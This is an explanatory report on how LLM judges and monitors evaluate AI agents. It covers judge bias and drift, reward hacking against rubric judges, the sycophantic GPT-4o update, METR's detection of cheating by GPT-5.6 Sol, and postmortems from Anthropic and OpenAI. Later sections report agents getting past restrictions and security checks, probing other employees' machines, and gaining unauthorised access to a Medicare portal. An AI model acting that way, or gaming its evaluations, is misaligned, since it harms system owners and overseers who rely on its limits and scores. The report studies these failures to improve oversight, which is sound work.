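Measuring a judge's error rates once and applying them to every agent reduces the number of labels a central service needs, but it can make comparisons between agents badly wrong. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), judges marked answers by two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' raw scores put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put it 22 or 33 points behind, depending on the judge. The confidence intervals excluded the true difference every time.

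This happened because both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. When each model's estimate used labels from its own answers, prediction-powered inference put Gemma ahead, though by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

The same can happen at the refund desk with less extreme numbers. Suppose a second agent also mishandles 2% of its cases, but the judge's false-alarm rate on its longer replies is 8%, so the judge flags 9.4% of its runs. If the company corrects this with the first agent's false-alarm rate of 5%, the estimated fault rate is 5.9%, about three times the true figure. Fiedler found that such errors grow as Youden's J falls, because the correction divides by J. He recommends publishing J for each agent and the difference between agents, both with confidence intervals. These figures may not be enough when two agents are nearly equal. On mathematics questions,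 J was similar for the two models, but the shared correction still produced a clear difference where there was almost none.

Labelling 400 runs for each of 200 agents means reading 80,000 runs. Annotators in Counsel needed 20 minutes for each customer-service run, and at that rate the labelling would take about 27,000 hours. Few companies will do this, so a more realistic plan is to measure the judge separately on the agents that matter most and treat small differences between the others as unproven.

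### When every score moves together

A shared judge also makes the scores of different agents move together. If the refund judge's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 7%, the flagged share rises from 6.5% to about 8.5% for an agent with 2% faults, and from 12.5% to 14.3% for an agent with 10% faults. All 200 agents appear to get worse by roughly two points in the same week, which is more than the refund agent's score would move if its fault rate doubled. There would then be hundreds of false alerts at once, instead of the couple of dozen a week described earlier, and they would still be there in the second week.

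A loss of recall is harder to notice. If recall falls from 80% to 60%, the refund agent's flagged share drops from 6.5% to 6.1%. This looks like a slight improvement on the dashboard, but the judge now misses twice as many faults.

Scores that move together are a good hint that the judge has changed, but the agents may also run on the same underlying model or use the same payment system, and a failure in either could hurt all of them at once.

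Adding judges helps only partly, because judges share many errors. If ten judges each score 100 sessions, calculating the margin of error as if there were 1,000 separate observations is wrong, so *Agreement Overstates Evidence* uses a test that counts each judged item once. Shared errors can also lean in one direction. Half of the unanimous mistakes that Kohli found were wrong verdicts of "contradiction", though only a sixth of the items were contradictions. In a check that compares replies with tool results, errors like these would lower every agent's score.

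### Re-scoring frozen traces

To find out whether the judge or the agent has changed, a team can regularly re-score a fixed set of old traces with the current judge. The traces stay the same, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the judge, its prompt or the software that runs it.

Suppose the set contains 100 sound and 100 faulty refund traces, all labelled by people. In May the judge flags 5 of the sound traces and 80 of the faulty ones. In June the live flagged share rises from 6.5% to 13.5%, and on the frozen traces the judge now flags 12 of the sound ones and 85 of the faulty ones. With the new rates, the formula gives (0.135 − 0.12) / (0.85 − 0.12), or about 2%, the same as in May, so there is no sign that the agent has changed. If the live share had risen to 16%, the formula would give 5.5%, which would suggest that the agent had got worse as well.

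These estimates are rough because each error rate comes from only 100 traces. Detecting that the judge has changed is easier, because the comparison uses the same traces both times. If seven sound traces go from pass to flag and none go the other way, random variation would produce such a one-sided result less than 2% of the time. After the software update at the refund desk, the reply-only judge's flags on the same 100 clean runs fell from 33 to 23, which on a live dashboard would have looked like a ten-point improvement in the agent.

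Li automated this comparison. The monitor mixes frozen, human-labelled items into the stream at regular intervals and keeps a running total, like a gambler's stake, that starts at 1 and grows when the gap between the judge and the human labels moves in the direction of the bet. If the judge hasn't changed, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks it. A service that watches 13 criteria for changes in both directions would set the threshold at 520 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm within 5%.

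A second total tracks the live scores. If the frozen items raise an alarm before the live scores do, or within a set period afterwards, the monitor attributes the change to the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the monitor identified the change in all 60 runs. With a stricter judge prompt, it gave the right cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 240 on summaries. Frozen items have to appear often enough for their alarm to arrive in time. If the judge and the agent change together, the monitor attributes the change only to the judge, so the team still has to re-examine the agent after correcting the judge.

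A new judge can also do more than shift every score by the same amount. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three openly available models score the same machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change, each needing a different response:

| What changed | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The general level of scores | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation | Recalibrate |
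| The order of the items | Some proposals trade places, and no adjustment to the old scores can recover the new order | Score the old items again |
| The ability to tell items apart | Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Don't use the new judge |

The Mistral result is the most worrying for anyone relying on a dashboard. The software reported no errors, and the judge's written explanations were still specific to each proposal, so a reviewer who read a few of them would probably have noticed nothing. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 judge calls on a frozen set are enough to tell the three cases apart before a new version goes live. Their rule gave the matching diagnosis on two later pairs of models, which is encouraging but a very small test.

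The frozen traces also have to resemble the live ones. Gemma 4 was clearly stricter than Gemma 3 on the frozen set, which included deliberately clean and flawed proposals. On a broader pool, the difference was about a third as large and might have been due to chance. After the Mistral update that ruined scores for proposals, the judge could still tell good from bad in code review, though it was more lenient. A company whose agents handle refunds, job applications and contracts would therefore need frozen traces from all three.

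## What happens when the score becomes a target

Once a company ranks its teams by their dashboard scores, or uses the scores to choose between versions of an agent, the scores can rise while the work stays the same or gets worse. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Re-scoring frozen traces can reveal a change in the judge, but not that a team has learned what the judge rewards, because the judge hasn't changed in that case and the agent's new behavior appears only in new runs.

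*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's bias and random noise. If a team only monitors the score, bias and noise make it inaccurate but do no further harm. When the team keeps the highest-scoring versions, it selects for bias and noise that raise the score, as well as for quality. Noise matters most when the team picks a winner from a few short tests, and bias matters most when it keeps adjusting the agent to raise its score. A team can also raise the score by changing which cases count, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

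### The luckiest version

Suppose the refund team writes ten versions of the agent's prompt, tests each on its own random 100 cases and keeps the best. If all ten versions handle 90% of cases correctly, the winner will score about 94% on average. After release its pass rate will drop back to 90%, and the team may waste a week looking for the cause.

If some versions really are better, part of the winner's lead is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much, which holds when quality and noise both follow a bell curve:

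expected quality = average + (score − average) × *V*q / (*V*q + *V*n)

Here *V*q is the variance in true quality between versions and *V*n is the variance of the noise. If the versions' true pass rates average 90% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and testing on 100 cases adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, the fraction *V*q/(*V*q + *V*n) is 4/13. A version that scores 95% then has an expected true pass rate of about 91.5%.

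Under these assumptions a higher score always means higher expected quality, so the team is right to pick the winner. But it would be a mistake to report the winning score as the agent's pass rate. The team can correct the estimate by testing the winner again on fresh cases.

The same problem affects teams that tune a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automatic prompt tuning for contract review, legal compliance and code quality. One judge prompt, tuned on 15 code directories, matched the reference scores exactly on 80% of them, but on only 52% of the full set of 54. Some of the drop may be because engineers scored the 15 directories and a language model scored the rest. The 80% figure was also imprecise, because each of the 15 directories counted for almost 7 percentage points.

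### Pushing a score too far

Suppose the judge gives higher helpfulness scores to replies that explain the restocking fee. At first this helps customers understand why they got $72 instead of $80. If the team keeps tuning for the score, the explanations may grow until customers have to search for the refund amount. Longer explanations were better in the replies the team originally used to check the judge, but they no longer are in the replies the agent writes now. Fresh cases wouldn't expose this, because the judge would make the same mistake on them.

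Gao and colleagues measured this effect with *reward models*, which give an answer a single score for how much people would like it. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "gold" score in place of human judgement. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" models on those labels. They optimised answers against a proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n*, a language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, they use the proxy's scores to gradually change the language model itself.

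As optimisation continued, the gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. For best-of-n, this formula fitted the gain in the gold score:

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

The distance *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would write unaided. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and for best-of-*n* that divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly further optimisation reduces that rate. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at *d* = α/β.

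With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gain peaks at 1 when *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of about 22,000 answers raises *d* to 3 and reduces the gain to 0.75, because the larger search finds answers that score higher on the proxy but are worse.

For reinforcement learning the formula was *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*), which also rises to a peak and then declines. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more labels, withstood more optimisation. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, which fits the example of the ever-longer explanations.

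Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with newer models to find out how the limit depends on the number of labels. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(ln *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of labelled comparisons and *K* is *d*². Optimising further therefore stops paying once *K* reaches about ln *M*, and ten times as many labels raise that limit by only 2.3. As they increased *M* from 600 to 300,000, the √ln *M* part of the formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gold score. An LLM judge that applies a written rubric has no such set of training comparisons, so a refund team can't use this formula to decide when to stop.

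### Training against a rubric

The same rise and fall occurs when LLM judges score answers with rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the small model GPT-4o-mini used rubrics to score answers from Qwen3-8B, and training rewarded high-scoring answers. Every 20 training steps, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much, grade Qwen3-8B's answers to questions from a different benchmark. These grades did not influence the training.

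On medical questions, the training judge's and the stronger judge's scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31%. By step 600, the training judge's score had reached 72%, while the stronger judge's had fallen below 31%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. By then, the answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length.

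On the medical questions used for training, the average score late in the run was 98%. A dashboard that used the training judge on similar questions would have shown a nearly perfect score. Averaging over more answers wouldn't have cancelled out the training judge's errors, because they were almost all in one direction. It often accepted criteria that the stronger judge rejected, but the reverse happened for at most 3.1% of criteria.

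No people graded these answers, so the "gold" score comes from another model. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in either judge couldn't make one score fall while the other rose. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers changed, but the repeated headings and placeholder lists make a real decline more likely.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the damage from optimizing a proxy depends on how accurate the proxy is among the best answers, not on its average accuracy. If this is right, a company could be misled by checking its refund judge on a random sample of ordinary runs. The judge might agree with people on 95% of them and still be poor at ranking the polished replies that months of tuning produce.

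### Services that tune prompts automatically

Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the same failure can arise from changing a model's parameters, choosing among its outputs or rewriting its prompt, so a team can run into it without retraining the model. One advantage of changing prompts is that people can read every edit. But a one-line edit can change an agent's behaviour a great deal, so limiting the length of edits doesn't limit their effect.

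Amazon sells a service that rewrites prompts to raise an evaluator's score. According to AWS's *Define evaluation methods*, the default evaluator is a Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge that compares each answer with a reference answer and scores its accuracy, completeness and expression. Its prompt states that, if there are no special instructions, a more concise answer is always better and explanation is "strictly NOT needed". If the refund team used the service with this judge, its agent could stop explaining the restocking fee, even if customers valued the explanation.

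The default judge also receives no tool calls, so an edit that made the agent skip the eligibility check might not lower the score. A customer can supply a rubric, but the service merges it with the three general criteria and suggests giving the customer's rubric a weight of 0.3 to 0.6, which leaves 40% to 70% of the score to criteria the customer didn't choose.

AWS advises customers to test the tuned prompt on examples the optimiser hasn't used. It also tells anyone writing a scoring program to try it on obviously bad outputs, and warns, "If a trivial answer scores well, the optimizer will find that shortcut."

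Wahi's experience suggests the warning is justified. In one compliance task, an LLM judge checked whether the agent's reasoning agreed with a human reviewer's. Automatic tuning raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. LLM judges can credit work that doesn't deserve it, and optimising for their scores makes such work more common.

Errors in the labels can do even more damage. In another of Wahi's tasks, a software bug had marked some faulty contracts as compliant. The agent correctly flagged missing tax clauses, the judge counted this as an error, and the optimiser removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt. The score improved because the agent had stopped doing part of its job. These reports come from one engineer, who used test sets of 9 to 100 cases and mostly ran them once, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

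Some gains from automatic tuning persist under other judges. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) compares ten prompts from each of two tuning methods. The Llama judge that had guided the tuning rated the new method's prompts higher, and so did every judge from other model families that later scored the same stored answers.

The choice of judge can also affect how well tuned prompts transfer to other judges. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) found that prompts tuned against a lenient judge transferred better to a strict judge than the reverse, and therefore recommends tuning with lenient judges. That advice seems risky for compliance, where a lenient judge may miss the faults that matter.

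### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

The best-documented case from a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished rolling out in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had kept the model from being too agreeable. It also believes the user ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer agreement.

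Before launch, the update's scores on OpenAI's prepared tests were generally fine, including those for behaviour. People also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which compare a small group of users who get the new version with others who don't. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its launch evaluations measured it. The company decided to trust the positive results and release the update.

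The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please users would likely do well. The refund agent could have the same problem if its team tuned it for customer satisfaction and then evaluated it on the same measure.

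Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. Without hindsight, it is hard to judge how much weight the testers' impressions deserved, because OpenAI doesn't report how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy to its launch evaluations, and to block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

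### Changing what counts

A team can also improve its score by having its agent escalate hard cases to people. Suppose a refund agent gets 1,000 cases, 800 of them routine and 200 hard. It handles 95% of the routine cases and 60% of the hard ones correctly, for a success rate of 88%. The team then tells it to escalate 150 of the hard cases, although the procedure requires the agent to decide them itself. The agent now completes 850 cases and gets 790 right, so the dashboard shows a success rate of 93%. But the agent resolves 90 fewer cases correctly, and staff have 150 more to handle.

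The rise comes entirely from leaving out the escalated cases, and every verdict on a completed case could still be right. The rate would be 79% if the dashboard counted the escalated cases as failures and 94% if it counted them as successes.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had to make a similar choice in June 2026 when it was estimating the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. It doesn't measure how long the model can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

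METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The model's result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts. The table shows METR's estimates beside the invented refund figures.

| How the disputed cases count | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (95% interval) | Refund agent's success rate |
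|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 79% |
| Not at all | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 93% |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | 94% |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives the lowest estimate. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which made the interval very wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Even the lowest depends on how much of the cheating METR detected, and METR believes the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

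METR had a standard rule and published the alternatives, which helps. A company can do the same by deciding how escalations count before it looks at the results. No single way of counting them is right for the refund agent, because the procedure requires it to escalate ineligible orders. A code-based check could use the eligibility result to separate required escalations from avoidable ones. The dashboard should also show the escalation rate beside the success rate, so a manager can see when one rises because of the other.

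### Defences, and the evidence for them

A central service can hide some of its evaluators from the teams whose agents they score. If an agent's published score rises by six points and its score from a withheld evaluator doesn't change, the company has good reason to doubt the improvement. *Rubric Dropout* provides the best evidence for this, since a judge not used in training showed the decline while the training judge's score was still rising. That judge was also stronger and from another model family, so withholding it from training may not be the only reason it caught the decline. A withheld judge that shares the published judge's errors would miss the same problems.

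Withholding evaluators stops teams from running all the live checks before release. The company could publish most of its evaluators and withhold a few, but it would have to avoid choosing versions by the withheld scores, because the withheld evaluators would then become targets too.

Withheld test cases are a weaker safeguard. They can reveal a prompt that won by luck or was overfitted to its examples, but if the same judge scores them, their scores will have the same bias. Wahi set aside 19 of 100 contract cases and gave the tuning process only the overall pass rate on them. That rate rose by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 11.1 on the cases used for tuning. Wahi considers this good evidence of a real improvement, but the 10.5-point rise represents only two more passes among the 19 cases.

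People sometimes notice problems that the metrics miss. In Wahi's project, one automatic edit replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, so the judge stopped returning scores. The software replaced each missing score with a 3 out of 5, which happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real scores had been. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt as the best. Only a human audit caught the problem. This and the GPT-4o case are anecdotes, and neither Wahi nor OpenAI measured how many problems such reviews miss. If *Chasing the Tail* is right about where proxies fail, auditors should read some of the highest-scoring runs as well as the flagged ones.

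Outcome measures don't depend on a judge's opinion of the reply. For the refund agent, they could include whether the ledger matches the authorised amount, how many refunds staff later reverse, and how many customers write again about the same order. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses known outcomes to write a judging rubric that is less likely to reward fluent text. It treats the judge's pass rate on failed runs as a direct measure of how far the judge has drifted from the real goal.

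Fixed rules can also override a judge. In about 50 rounds of Wahi's tuning, automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi didn't run the same tuning without the checks, so it isn't clear how many of these changes people would have caught anyway.

Rotating the criteria has the most direct experimental support. Yang and colleagues randomly left out part of the rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion was rewarded every time. With about half the criteria left out, the stronger judge scored the 8-billion-parameter model 2 points higher on medical questions and 7 points higher on science late in training than without rotation. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without rotation. Leaving out 60% of the criteria worked slightly worse than leaving out none, as did giving more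 weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them individually, because otherwise a near-duplicate of a dropped criterion could keep rewarding the same habit.

That experiment rotated the criteria during training but always used the full rubric for evaluation. A dashboard that rotated its published criteria every month would lose its trend line. A service could keep a fixed set of criteria for the trend and rotate a second set that teams don't see, though none of these studies tested this.

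Rotation also leaves badly written criteria in place, so *RubricArmor* (2026) complements it by repairing defects in the rubric before optimisation begins. New human labels can help during optimisation. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into *k* equal stages, and training a proxy on fresh human labels for each, adds β*d* ln *k* to the final quality. The refund team would therefore have people label the agent's latest runs and correct the judge before each new round of tuning.

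## Reports from systems in use, and surveys of those who run them

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the faults or had a record of which runs had failed. Companies that run live systems rarely have such a record, but some publish *postmortems*, accounts of what went wrong, when it began and how they found it. Postmortems are the closest thing to a field test of automated checks, though each company decides which incidents to write about and what to include.

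### Six faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude. The faults made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, though the models hadn't changed. Anthropic was relying on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups.

The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third made a model sometimes discard the most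 likely next token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. By late August the complaints had grown numerous enough that it opened an investigation. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An evaluation that scores only the end result passes a run in which the model makes a mistake and recovers, just as it passes a run with a silent fault.

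The fault's small share of traffic would also have made it hard to detect by scoring a sample of sessions. With the refund judge's error rates, a service would need to score about 28,000 sessions before a 0.8-point rise in faults, and another 28,000 after it, to have a good chance of detecting the rise. But the share of requests understates how many people had a problem. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while the fault was active had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many misrouted messages, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

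In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three more faults, this time in Claude Code and related products. The first was a deliberate choice to shorten long waits by lowering the default amount of reasoning. Anthropic's internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, but users told the company they would rather wait. The tests correctly showed that quality would fall, though they couldn't measure how much the loss mattered to users.

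The second was a bug. Anthropic meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, but the software deleted it again on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had done things, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The bug had got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

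A judge that read whole sessions might have detected the repetition. But Amazon's service counts a session as complete after at most 60 minutes without activity, and this fault appeared only after an hour, so the judge could have scored these sessions before anything went wrong.

The third was an instruction to keep answers short, which Anthropic released after several weeks of testing found no problem. While investigating complaints, the company removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. This was a success for automated evaluation, although the tests were offline and the company was already looking for a problem.

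| Fault | Began | Fixed | Days | What Anthropic's checks showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 | Missed the decline |
| Wrong characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | Missed the decline |
| Most likely token discarded | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | 9 to 18 | Missed the decline |
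| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | Slightly worse results, which Anthropic accepted |
| Reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | Passed every review and test |
| Limits on answer length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | No problem at first, then a 3% drop in a broader set |

(For the first fault, the fix took until 18 September to reach every platform.)

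After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on live systems. In spring 2026, its evaluations again initially failed to reproduce the reported problems. That isn't strong evidence against the promised evaluations, because the 2026 faults were in Claude Code and related products, while the 2025 faults were in the underlying servers.

Some customers measure agents' performance themselves. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Stella Laurenzo analysed 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 Claude Code sessions and published a complaint on 2 April 2026. She dated the decline in quality to February, before the first change that Anthropic identified, so she may have measured something other than the effects of those changes. Her analysis still shows that a heavy user can study an agent's traces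 without waiting for the supplier.

Most customers had to wait for an explanation. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced on its public status page for the first incident, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the root causes. During those weeks, a customer that ran both its agents and its judge on the affected models could have had faults in both and been unable to tell them apart from its dashboard.

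### A monitor that OpenAI built after incidents

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI's account of its own system, describes the published case closest to a success for live monitoring. OpenAI had given a limited number of staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions of kinds that the company's pre-release evaluations hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access.

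In one incident, OpenAI asked the model to work on a public benchmark and post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat tool. But the benchmark's instructions were for participants to post to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed those instructions and got past the restrictions meant to keep it off outside sites. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries, which a low score arriving twenty minutes later wouldn't have prevented.

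In another incident, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a security check blocked it, the model worked around the check and told the user so in its comments. A judge that read the whole trace would have seen this admission, but one that scored each tool call separately might have passed them all, since OpenAI notes that every step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own. The company's new question for its monitor is "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

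The monitor checks a running session for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. It falls between online evaluation and a guardrail because it evaluates actions that have already happened but can stop later ones.

To test the monitor and its other new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI considered everything they missed low-severity. It does not report a recall or false-alarm rate. The tasks came from incidents OpenAI already knew about, so the test gives little information about new kinds of misbehaviour.

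The severity ratings are debatable too. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other live machines without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on a machine, which did no damage because it timed out. A company would call this minor if it rated severity by the result, but might not if it rated the action.

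OpenAI describes the first version as deliberately conservative, and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less. The false-alarm rate matters because users who often dismiss mistaken alerts may start to dismiss correct ones. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new offline tests, and reports that models which improved on these tests behaved more safely in use. It says that limited, monitored use revealed the problems, but not who or what first noticed each one or how long that took.

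When OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, it had restored limited access for several weeks and had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This does not rule out circumvention that went unobserved, a limitation that another incident from that summer illustrates.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the agent was looking for information about public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. It viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names that weren't public. In a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records.

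The timeline below comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that compiles press reports and statements from the company and the government.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
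| 11 September | The agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency informs Australia's national cybersecurity authority |
| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |

OpenAI says the discovery came from a review of its earlier training and evaluation activity. The review followed a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evidence had therefore apparently been in the records for about eight weeks before anyone recognised it. The portal's own defences hadn't raised the alarm either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why.

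A better evaluator could have shortened only those first eight weeks. OpenAI took roughly four more weeks to notify the government. It attributes that delay to checking the facts, and later acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The agency then took 12 days to ask for details. An organisation that wants to know how quickly it would respond to a bad score should therefore measure the time from the agent's action to somebody's decision, because the evaluation service's processing time may be a very small part of it.

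### Which faults become public

Even if automated checks were fairly good, the way incidents become public would make it look as if the checks rarely caught anything and users or chance reviews found most faults. These cases therefore don't show that the checks work poorly.

Suppose a company's agents develop 20 faults in a year. Automated evaluation catches 8 before release, and the company fixes them without publishing anything. Customers notice 4 of the remaining 12, and the company writes a postmortem about each. Nobody notices the other 8, so they are still there. Someone who read only the four postmortems would wrongly conclude that evaluation had missed every fault and customers had caught every one.

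Companies that sell monitoring have the opposite incentive, because they benefit from publicising the faults their product caught but not the ones it missed. Neither kind of account can provide a recall figure, because nobody knows the total number of faults.

Postmortems also tend to cover faults that users can see. Claude Code's many users are mostly programmers, who can tell when code doesn't work. Anyone who used the updated GPT-4o could see its flattery. But a customer who gets a refund without an eligibility check sees nothing wrong and has no reason to complain. The way Anthropic learned of its faults would therefore work badly for the faults that matter most to compliance, which users don't see.

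The Medicare access was closer to a silent fault, since it disrupted nothing the public would notice. It came to light because another incident had prompted OpenAI to search its old records. A company could search its records on a schedule and run each new check on stored traces as well as new ones. That would find some unreported faults, but only of the kinds the checks cover.

### What practitioners told NIST

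Workshops and surveys can reach organisations that have never had a public incident. Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal experts, one for 26 outside experts and a larger one with 157 participants. (Their report gives a total of over 250, but these figures add up to 216.) They also collected 87 papers about monitoring AI systems after release. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team classified extracts from the papers in the same way. This produced six categories of monitoring:

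| Category | What it measures | An example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of refunds with the right amount |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | How often the payment tool fails to respond |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Whether customers understand the restocking fee |
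| Security | Weaknesses that attackers could exploit | Whether a stranger can talk the agent into a refund |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Whether the agent honours legal rights to a refund |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people and society | Whether wrongful refusals fall mainly on one group |

A dashboard with tiles for quality, safety and compliance covers parts of several categories but usually none of the last one. The categories also overlap. Anthropic's misdirected requests were an operational fault that users saw as poor answers. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. A fault like this could easily go unexplained for longer if separate teams monitor servers and answer quality.

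Compliance was one of the two categories with the fewest statements from participants. The difficulties they raised about compliance were mostly about what to monitor, while those about functionality were mostly about how to monitor it. This fits experience with refund policies, where most of the work is deciding what each clause requires.

Rao and colleagues group the obstacles common to all six categories under five headings: trusted methods and tools, visibility, the pace of change, incentives, and resources. Several specific complaints apply directly to central evaluation. One participant said that variation in how teams calculate their metrics "prevents us from building easy platform capabilities for monitoring". Others said that they lacked reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. Some also said it was unclear what to do once monitoring had found an anomaly, which is worrying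 because a score protects people only if it leads to action.

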